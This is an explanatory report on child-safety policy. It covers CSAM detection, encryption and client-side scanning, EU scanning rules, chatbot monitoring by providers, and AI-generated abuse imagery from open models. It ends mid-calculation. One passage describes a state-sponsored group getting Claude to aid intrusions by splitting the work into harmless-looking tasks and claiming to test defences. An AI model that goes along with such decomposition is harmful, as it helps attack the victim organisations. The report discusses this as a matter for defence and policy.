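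A hash list cannot detect an image that nobody has reported before, so companies look for new images with classifiers, which are models trained to estimate how likely an image is to be CSAM. Classifiers make more mistakes because they have no confirmed original to compare the image with. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), OpenAI uses both methods on files that people upload to ChatGPT. It checks the files against hashes from its own staff and from Thorn, and uses Thorn's classifier to find material that may be new. Grooming is harder to detect because software has to interpret a conversation.

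Companies report the CSAM they find to NCMEC, which passes the reports to police. In 2025 NCMEC received 21.3 million reports, and five companies sent more than three quarters of the industry reports. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

The total is a poor guide to how much abuse there is. Only 48% of the reported images were unique, and more than 10% of companies' reports lacked enough information to show where the offence happened. Reports of online enticement rose by 158% in a year, partly because a 2024 law made companies report it. Snap, which owns Snapchat, says its reports fell significantly after it worked with NCMEC to make them more useful to police.

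### What end-to-end encryption hides

A server cannot match an encrypted photograph against a hash list, because encryption makes the photograph look like random data and a different key produces different data. The messaging company can still examine profile pictures and anything else outside the encrypted messages, and it can act on user reports. When a user reports an encrypted chat, Meta receives a decrypted portion of it, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Safer Private Messaging* (2021). Reporting helps if a child realises that something is wrong, but two adults who trade CSAM have no reason to report each other.

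Child-protection groups point to large drops in reports when companies can scan fewer private messages. Facebook began introducing end-to-end encryption in December 2023. The number of incidents reported to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million that year to 29.2 million in 2024, even after analysts adjusted for a change in how companies bundle reports, according to the NZ Herald. NCMEC's *Briefly* calls Facebook's encryption the most likely factor. In the EU, a change in privacy law took away companies' permission to scan messages in December 2020. Reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% until legislators restored the permission, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

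These falls in detection are good evidence that scanning finds a lot of CSAM, because millions of offenders are unlikely to have stopped just as companies stopped looking. They do not show how many children police would have rescued with the missing reports, many of which would have contained old images. But old images still matter to the people in them. One child's pictures have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC, which argues that finding and removing such images also protects survivors' privacy.

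NCMEC says companies should not adopt end-to-end encryption without a proven way to detect and report exploitation. Client-side scanning is the main candidate, because the user's device can scan a message before encrypting it.

### Apple's plan to match photographs on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced the most carefully designed version so far. It covered photographs uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, but not messages. Each iPhone would carry an unreadable copy of a hash list. Before uploading a photograph, the phone would calculate its hash, compare it with the list and attach the encrypted result. The result could not be read on the phone, even by its owner. Apple could decrypt the results only after an account had accumulated about 30 matches. An employee would then look at copies of the matching pictures and report confirmed CSAM to NCMEC.

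The threshold was meant to prevent false accusations. One innocent photograph might match by chance, but 30 in the same account almost certainly would not, and Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. This estimate assumes that false matches are accidental. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's devices and created pairs of different images with the same hash. Someone could in principle send a victim harmless-looking pictures designed to match. Apple replied that a second hash check on its servers and the human review would catch these.

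Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also introduced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It kept a separate feature, Communication Safety, which detects nudity on a child's device and warns the child. A reader quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) says Communication Safety is meant to protect children from nude images, while CSAM scanning is meant to catch adults. Warning only the child avoids most of the surveillance objection, but it does nothing about adults who trade CSAM with each other.

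### False positives and the fear of wider use

Small error rates matter more for messages than for age checks because people send so many messages. Suppose a service carries a billion images a day, of which 10,000 are CSAM. A classifier that catches 90% of the CSAM and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would produce 9,000 correct flags and about a million false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged images would be CSAM. If the false-positive rate were one in a million, there would be only about 1,000 false flags, and 90% of the flagged images would be CSAM. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an argument about "scanning" needs to specify the method. Matching images against confirmed CSAM can be accurate enough at this scale, but a classifier for new images may not be.

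A mistaken flag can do serious harm even when humans review it. In 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times about a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's classifier flagged the picture, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

Companies that scan messages in the EU must publish their error rates and false positives from February 2027, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog. This should provide better data.

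The cryptographers' other objection would apply even to a scanner that made no mistakes. Because a phone cannot determine what a hash represents, if a government got the hash of a protest leaflet onto the list, the same software would identify everyone who had a copy. Fourteen computer scientists, including Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and Whitfield Diffie, made this case in *Bugs in Our Pockets* in 2021. For the same reason, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton publicly warned against using a system they had built, which was similar to Apple's.

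Apple answered that it would use only hashes supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, and would refuse government demands to add anything else. The two-country rule makes secret additions harder, but the refusal is only a promise, and Apple obeys the laws of the countries where it sells phones. By 2023 Apple had adopted much of its critics' position, telling child-safety campaigners that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to bulk surveillance.

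NCMEC calls these "slippery-slope" arguments. Companies have matched hashes on their own servers for more than a decade, with no well-known case of a company using the lists against dissidents. But a server-side scanner can search only what people choose to store or send in readable form. People who fear it can use an encrypted service, and client-side scanning would remove that alternative.

### The EU regulation in late 2026

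The European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse in 2022 that would have let authorities order services to scan messages, including encrypted ones. Opponents call it "Chat Control". In November 2025 the Council, which represents member states' governments, dropped compulsory scanning and chose to let companies scan voluntarily. Critics quoted by Tsai thought the new text would still penalise services that declined to scan.

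Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo voluntarily scan private messages, which requires an exemption from EU privacy law. That exemption expired on 3 April 2026. In July, EU governments restored it until April 2028 but excluded end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Negotiators are now arguing about the permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), from the privacy community anoni.net, summarises a leaked German diplomatic cable in which at least nine governments want companies to be free to look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches only for known material and only of specific users. It also wants a judge to approve them, according to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.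 The Parliament would accept compulsory searches on those terms, so its position is not more lenient in every respect.

By late November, negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages from the regulation. But a proposal leaked on 1 December from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would delete the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says the deletion could permit client-side scanning, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the regulation, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

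The negotiators aimed to finish on 8 December but were still divided a few days before. If they fail, the temporary rules continue until 2028. This history supports a more modest version of the cryptographers' worry, that the next negotiation can undo a legal limit on scanning. It doesn't show a narrow system gradually expanding, because the Commission asked for broad powers from the start.

### Monitoring conversations with chatbots

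End-to-end encryption stops the company that carries a message from reading it, but in a chatbot conversation the company's model is the recipient. Ordinary encryption keeps out eavesdroppers while messages are in transit, but the provider can normally read everything.

*Our commitment to community safety* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company uses this access. Classifiers and other automated systems check what users write and how they behave. Trained staff read flagged conversations, along with the surrounding context, and can ban the user. If they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police, whether or not the user has named a target, a weapon and a time.

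OpenAI handles CSAM separately and reports to NCMEC any users who upload or request it. It sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Police referrals are much rarer, at just over 200 in the third quarter, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline. Outsiders cannot tell whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed or what police found.

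OpenAI handles suicide risk differently depending on the user's age. In August 2025, it said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, out of respect for users' privacy. A few weeks later, on the day Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a different rule for minors. "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens," he wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025). If a user under 18 was considering suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

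This makes errors in OpenAI's age prediction more serious. If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, OpenAI may not make the call that Altman promised, and if it mistakes an adult for a teenager, OpenAI could tell the authorities about a conversation it would otherwise have kept private.

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's cannot read the conversations. If software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, the parents receive an alert containing only the information they need to help. This is a reasonable compromise, and less intrusive than the logs that ITIF fears under the CHATBOT Act, but the alerts have to work. In October 2026, the Los Angeles Times covered a report that they had failed (Chakarian 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

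OpenAI has faced anger for telling the police either too much or too little about its users. Al-Sibai described in Futurism the backlash after the company disclosed in 2025 that it might report users. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI over a mass shooting that February in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell police. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, notes that no court has tested the claims or applied this kind of duty to warn to an AI company. If the province wins, chatbot companies will have a strong reason to report more doubtful cases, and police will visit more people who were venting or writing fiction.

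### If the provider could not read the conversation

A chatbot has to process a user's words in readable form, so it cannot work quite like an encrypted messaging app. The nearest equivalent is to run the model inside protected hardware that the provider's staff cannot see into. The user's device checks that the hardware is running approved software, then exchanges encrypted messages with it. Apple uses this kind of design, called Private Cloud Compute, for some of its AI features.

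| Safeguard | If the provider cannot read conversations |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a dangerous request or suggests a helpline | Still works |
| A classifier blocks a reply | Works if it runs inside the protected hardware |
| Alert to a parent | Works only if the hardware may send a signal out |
| Staff review before a ban or a call to police | Lost, unless the user or the hardware releases the conversation |
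| Linking several accounts to one attacker | Mostly lost |
| Giving old conversations to investigators | Lost |

If a company could not read chatbot conversations, harm would mainly become harder to detect and investigate. A suicidal 15-year-old could still get a good reply, but no employee could check whether the model had handled the conversation badly. If the child died, the parents might have no record of the conversation unless it survived on the child's device. But staff could not browse conversations, and hackers would find much less to steal. The company would also have little to hand over to governments, which made 146 requests to OpenAI for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

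Letting the hardware send out alerts would restore some of the safeguards, but it would also revive the argument about client-side scanning. Users would have to trust whoever decides what triggers an alert. Altman seems to want something similar. In the same statement, he promised features that would keep data private even from OpenAI's employees, with exceptions for automated monitoring and human review of the most serious risks. He also wants conversations with AI to be legally protected like conversations with doctors and lawyers.

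### Misuse monitoring and identity checks for dangerous capabilities

AI safety advocates have their own reasons to want providers to monitor users. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, recommended in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that companies offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services they control and screen customers before giving them access. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues examined real-time monitoring and activity logs for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. They also warned that these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power, so AI safety advocates disagree among themselves as well.

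One argument for monitoring is that a provider that can see a pattern across requests has a better chance of detecting misuse than a model that judges each request separately. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model they were testing a company's defences. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the victims.

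Some companies already check identities. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking developers for government ID if they wanted to use its most advanced models through its API. In February 2026, it began offering fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work to people who verified their identity.

Neither ally's usual position fits this problem. The age checks that child-protection groups want would not stop a 40-year-old bioterrorist. Zero-knowledge proofs make age checks less invasive, but in their simplest form they would not work well here either. Proving that someone is over 18 does not show whether they work in a legitimate laboratory, and using a new anonymous proof each time makes it hard to keep out banned users. A screening system needs more information about each person than an age check does, but from far fewer people, because someone who wants help with an essay would never have to show ID.

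Privacy groups have concentrated on age checks and message scanning, and neither EFF nor Fight for the Future seems to have published a detailed response to screening customers who want access to dangerous capabilities. Their general arguments partly apply. Fight for the Future's fear of retaliation against dissenters, for instance, extends to a list of everyone who has asked for advanced help with viruses or hacking, which could include security researchers who criticise a government.

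Monitoring is the harder dispute because it covers everybody. The German Bar Association says searches of private messages should require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and a named suspect. Applied to chatbots, that standard would rule out most of the monitoring OpenAI does now, and it would probably have prevented Anthropic from noticing an attacker whom nobody yet suspected. EFF asks for targeted enforcement against bad actors, but a provider often cannot identify them without first automatically scanning everyone's conversations. Privacy advocates could reasonably accept automated checks for a short list of catastrophic uses and still oppose human review of anything else. AI safety advocates would then have to say how long providers should keep the logs, because a company that deletes conversations every night cannot detect an attack spread over several weeks.

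## Open image and video models and AI-generated abuse material

OpenAI can report users who ask ChatGPT for CSAM, but if someone runs an image model on a home computer, no company sees the request. Most AI-generated CSAM comes from open models, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn.

Offenders choose these models partly to avoid surveillance. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline with legal permission to view and assess CSAM, monitors forums where offenders trade advice. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes forums that warn members against company-run services because a company could trace them. This suggests that monitoring deters some offenders but also pushes them towards software nobody monitors.

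### How downloadable models became the main source

An image model learns from very large numbers of captioned pictures. Once it has learned what horses and beaches look like, it can draw a horse on a beach even if no training picture showed one. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no CSAM.

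Anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off its filters, fine-tune it (train it further on new images), and share the modified version. Sharing probably spreads the problem most, because one person with technical skill can supply thousands of people who have none.

In December 2025, the IWF's analysts found 202 modified models on one forum. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Offenders have also trained models on images of Olivia, the IWF's name for a woman now in her twenties whose abuser took pictures of her when she was between three and eight. Synthetic images plainly do harm in her case, although some people argue that such images harm nobody.

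*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to 2022 and contrasts two releases from that year. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could turn a short description into a realistic picture. OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data, had outsiders test the safeguards, filtered both requests and results, and suspended suspicious users. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit images, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of real people.

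Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights in August 2022. The company had trained it on LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included pornography and some CSAM. Stability AI supplied a filter for explicit results, which users could easily turn off, and a licence that it had no practical way to enforce. About a month later, researchers published a method for teaching image models to depict a particular person from a few photographs. Early misuse had mostly targeted celebrities, but now someone could target a child using a school photograph. Apps soon let people with no technical knowledge do the same.

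DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in both access and training data, so comparing them does not show which mattered more. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, is a better test of filtering. Its weights were open, like the first version's, but Stability AI had removed adult images from the training data, and users complained that it was useless for generating nudity. Kamachee and colleagues searched a popular site for sharing models and images and found at least 179,345 results for explicit images made with the first generation of Stable Diffusion, compared with 128 for the second.

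Much of that gap probably reflects popularity. The same site had 37,075 adult-oriented modified versions of the first generation and 186 of the second. The paper's ratios of adult to ordinary versions, 0.49 and 0.20, imply that the first generation also had about 80 times as many ordinary versions. Relative to ordinary versions, the first generation had only about two and a half times as many adult ones as the second. However, the second generation may have been unpopular partly because of the filtering, in which case adjusting for popularity hides some of the filter's effect. The filtered models also still produced explicit images, according to later work cited in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

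### The same pattern in video

Kamachee and colleagues think this history is now repeating with video models. They are not hostile to open models. One of them, Stella Biderman, works at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and publishes open models.

The researchers could not lawfully search for CSAM, so they measured adult content in general. In October 2025 they identified ten families of open video models, each with a model downloaded more than 10,000 times in the previous month. They searched for each family's name on three ordinary and three adult Reddit forums, on the model-sharing site, and in an archive of that site's models. They counted a family as disproportionately used for adult content if its share of the adult results was larger than its share of the ordinary ones.

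One model family accounted for 40% of the results on the adult forums and 16% on the ordinary ones. On the model-sharing site and the archive, it accounted for 62% of the adult models and 41% of the ordinary ones. It also accounted for 94% of the site's adult videos, but this is only slightly more than its 91% share of the ordinary videos.

The paper describes four of the ten families as disproportionately used for adult content, but only one had a disproportionate share on all three measures. The other three each had one on a single measure. The evidence that a few models dominate is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which others are a problem.

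The researchers also looked for safeguards in the developers' technical reports. None of the ten developers reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore abilities they had tried to remove. The developer of the most used family said it had filtered all its training data but gave almost no details. One model that never appeared in the adult forum results had no reported safeguards, so a lack of reporting does not reliably predict misuse. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply.

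Adult content does not reliably indicate abuse, because much of it is lawful and may depict nobody real. Search results count posts rather than victims and omit privately made content. The study gives good reason to ask the most popular developer what its filter removed, but it cannot show how much CSAM came from that developer's models.

Closed models can cause similar problems if their owners allow it. xAI deliberately let users make adult videos with Grok Imagine, its closed video generator. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the adult results in the researchers' Reddit sample and a larger share of the ordinary results. For the most used family of open models, the share of ordinary results was no larger than the share of adult results.

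### How much AI-generated CSAM there is

NCMEC's totals are easy to misread. The center received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Kale and colleagues give 7,000 for the two years together, about a tenth of NCMEC's total. For 2025, NCMEC announced 1.5 million reports but has since reduced the figure to just over 400,000.

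Amazon accounts for almost all of that correction. Before training its models, it scanned billions of items from the public web and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible CSAM. After human review, Amazon concluded that 99.6% of the reports were false positives and withdrew them, leaving 4,376 confirmed. The confirmed reports concerned images and videos that Amazon had kept out of its training data, not material that its models had made.

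Amazon set its system to accept loose matches with known CSAM, which made hash matching far less accurate than it can be. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), child-safety officials also complained that Amazon had not disclosed where it found the material, which could keep police from tracing offenders.

*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, explains how AI-related reports were mistaken for reports of AI-generated images. NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which a company might tick for an AI-generated image, a user's request for one, or an old photograph in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. The press release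 for a Senate bill then cited the article. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports and said that none involved AI-generated material. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports had contained minimal data and that it had only just learned about the false positives.

NCMEC now divides the 2025 reports by type.

| What the reports describe | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | More than 12,000 |
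| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a written prompt | More than 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no written prompt in the report | More than 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A connection to AI that the report does not explain | More than 200,000 |

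A sixfold rise from 2024 is still large, but about half of the 2025 reports do not specify AI's role in the offence. Only about 7,000 clearly describe a user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. Companies also fail to recognise much of this material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in the reports, while the companies had labelled about 11,000 as AI-generated. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims from 2024 and 2025, and many of the offenders were people in the child's life.

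Because the reports come mostly from companies, NCMEC's figures are better at showing misuse of online services than misuse of downloaded models.

In 2025, IWF analysts found and confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The analysts put 65% of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI images for which analysts recorded the child's sex.

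If the total rose by 14% and videos rose that much, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025. But in October 2026 the IWF announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025 (6,310 compared with 4,512, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). These counts depend partly on where analysts look, so the year-to-year trend is uncertain. The IWF also says AI material is still a small share of the CSAM it deals with.

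British children are reporting more faked images of themselves. A service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The figures reflect what the children suspected, so some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

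### Why developers cannot simply test for it

AI companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities by trying to make it use them, for example by asking a chatbot to write malware. Kale and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for CSAM because in the United States it is a crime to generate such an image intentionally, even to test a safeguard. Their summary of what different groups may legally do, mainly under US law, shows that few people could run a direct test.

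| | View CSAM | Use hashes of it | Train software on it | Generate it to test a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Police are allowed to test whether a model can produce CSAM, but they often lack the money or expertise. Developers have the expertise, but they either test lawful substitutes or avoid the subject. Testing substitutes can reveal a risk. For example, a model that readily produces both pornography and pictures of children can probably combine them. But a model that passes such tests may still be able to produce CSAM.

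The same laws hold back research on defences. To build a model that resists fine-tuning on abuse images, researchers would normally train it against examples of those images, but most are not legally allowed to possess any. They also lack a public benchmark for comparing companies' detection tools. Kale and colleagues call the restrictions ethical and necessary, and want governments to let vetted institutions run secure tests rather than relax the law for everybody.

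The UK has gone further. Its Crime and Policing Bill would let the government authorise selected bodies, such as AI developers and the IWF, to test models to see whether they can generate abuse material. The IWF has offered to independently audit models before and after release. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be compulsory, because a careless developer could decline to take part.

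The bill would also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an AI model designed to generate CSAM. Without such an offence, prosecutors may have to find illegal images on a suspect's computer even if the suspect has a model built to produce them. The government proposed a maximum sentence of five years. The offence should not cover general-purpose models that somebody could misuse, so it is aimed mainly at people who modify and share models, not at companies like Stability AI. In March 2026 the bill was in its late stages in the House of Lords, and the IWF expected it to become law within weeks.

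According to the IWF, no US federal law specifically bans these generators. A US district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of AI-generated CSAM, though not its production. The European Parliament wants EU law to cover the models, but was still negotiating with member states when the IWF published its report.

Authorised testing would be most useful for an open model before its release, because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. The test would be weak if testers only typed in prompts. They would also need to fine-tune the model as an offender might, and none of the ten video developers reported doing so, even for lawful adult content.

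### What filtering achieves

The simplest safeguard is to remove known CSAM from the training data, but a model can still combine things it has learned separately. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless pictures, training image models on photographs of blonde people and photographs of people in glasses, but none that showed both. Once the models had enough examples of each, they could draw blonde people wearing glasses.

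To prevent a model from combining children with sexual content, a developer has to filter one or the other out of its training data. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering out children, because a child is easier to define than sexually explicit conduct. They used pictures of children wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for CSAM. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset. The best one detected 94% of the images that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. Missing 6% of the images of children would still leave millions of them in a dataset of billions.

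They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the results. The filter removed 94% of the pictures of children from the smaller dataset, but 12 attempts with the filtered model still gave a 95% chance of producing a picture of a child wearing glasses. For the larger dataset, the filter removed about 87%, and nine attempts gave the same chance. The filter did make the children in the generated pictures look older, about 15 on average instead of seven or eight.

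Brief fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children undid most of the effect of filtering. The filtered models then needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers taught the models to depict a particular child.

The researchers also simulated a perfect filter by using a Pokémon character created after Stability AI trained an early version of Stable Diffusion. They could not get the model to draw the character by describing it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They concluded that filtering children out of training data gives closed models limited protection and open models none.

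Filtering also had side effects. A model trained on the larger filtered dataset was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because the filter had removed most pictures of them.

Glasses are a convenient but imperfect substitute. People of all ages wear them in ordinary photographs, so a model may combine them with children more easily than it would sexual content. The researchers also used much smaller datasets than commercial developers do, although they expect filtering to work even less well on larger ones. They did not test removing adult content instead, which Stability AI tried with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

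Kamachee and colleagues are more optimistic about filtering because they looked at what large numbers of people do, while Creţu and colleagues tested whether someone prepared to modify a model would succeed. Many people, including some teenagers who target classmates, will give up if a tool does not work immediately. But a filter stops them only until somebody gives them a modified version that works, so the value of filtering an open model depends heavily on the sites that distribute modified versions.

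Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, but most current methods are easy to reverse. Kamachee and colleagues cite an experimental method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on explicit images while still letting the model learn from harmless images. That would stop a casual user, but a more determined one could train for longer.

### What child-protection groups ask of developers and hosting sites

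The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human published safety-by-design commitments for generative AI in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI have signed up. The commitments cover a model's development, release and maintenance. Under them, developers should search their training data for CSAM and keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. They should also test models as far as the law allows, and label the output so that police can tell a generated image from a photograph of a child who needs rescuing.

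These commitments are voluntary, and the IWF wants legal duties. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a requirement that AI products be safe by design and a ban on apps that remove clothing from photographs. The IWF also wants companies to evaluate models before release, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. In polling for the IWF, 82% of UK adults said the government must ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design, but the poll does not show whether they would accept limits on open models.

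Kale and colleagues propose a narrower liability that would cover people who intentionally develop or distribute models built to make CSAM or to undress children in pictures. Other developers would have to assess the risks to children before deployment and disclose whether they had filtered their training data for CSAM. Disclosure would take little effort, and it would have answered some of the questions that the ten video developers ignored.

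Hosting sites could remove harmful models before many people download them. Some already block files that match a list of known abusive models, but this catches only exact copies. Kale and colleagues want the sites to agree on common rules, because otherwise models banned on one site can reappear on another. In May 2025 a large model-sharing site banned models of real people, under pressure from new laws and payment companies. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a mainstream site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

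Capable models are already on thousands of computers, so defenders of open models can fairly ask what new restrictions would achieve. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. They compare the problem to online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, although determined users could still find it. The comparison probably holds for a curious teenager, but it is much weaker for members of an offenders' forum, who already have what they need and share it privately. New safeguards would have more effect on future models, especially video models, whose quality is still improving.

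A ban on open models would also hinder outside research and could leave a few companies in control of the technology. Kamachee and colleagues accept both points and do not want to ban powerful open models. They also concede that some safeguards suit large companies better than small ones. A company with many customers can offer a model through its own servers for a few months, watch for misuse and then publish the weights, but a university group may not have the servers to do this. Rules based on computing power would not solve this problem, since the image and video models that cause the most trouble are far smaller than the largest language models.

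Openness can also help child protection. Researchers were able to find CSAM in LAION-5B in 2023 because its makers had published the dataset, and the makers released a cleaned version the next year. Outsiders could not have found such material in a closed company's data. This is a good argument for publishing datasets, or at least letting auditors inspect them, but a developer can do either without releasing a model's weights.

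Some US states are already legislating despite the disagreement. In April 2025 Arkansas passed a law that lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". Stability AI's first filter, which users could switch off, would be hard to defend under that standard. A developer that had carefully filtered its training data would have a better case, even if someone later fine-tuned the model to undo the filtering.

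## Capability thresholds and the dispute over releasing model weights

The image models behind most AI-generated CSAM are smaller and cheaper to train than the language models that worry AI safety groups. The laws those groups have fought for mostly cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. As a result, even one of the country's strictest state AI safety laws may contain no duties that apply to Stable Diffusion.

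### Compute, revenue and tests for dangerous abilities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they begin, so they can tell whether a law with a compute threshold will apply to them. A revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups. Testing a model's abilities measures more directly what legislators care about, but nobody can run the tests until the model exists, and a tester may miss an ability that a determined user would find.

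California's SB 1047, introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have required outside audits from 2028 and let a state agency change the definition of a covered model from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that a test based on size and cost could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. AI-generated abuse imagery supports his objection, although the debate at the time was about catastrophes.

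Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later and mainly requires transparency. Its text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who develops one must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A developer whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In that plan, the company sets its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it will take extra precautions, so much of what it has to do depends on its own tests.

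New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with $100 million in computing costs, as SB 1047 had, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Legislators then adopted California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*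 (2026).

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing, so SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year. The law also states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But the department's task is to keep the definition at the frontier of AI development, so its recommendations seem more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it.

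### How far Stable Diffusion falls below the line

The first version of Stable Diffusion reportedly took about 150,000 hours of work on A100 chips, which Nvidia makes for data centres. At full speed an A100 performs about 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the most that training could have used is:

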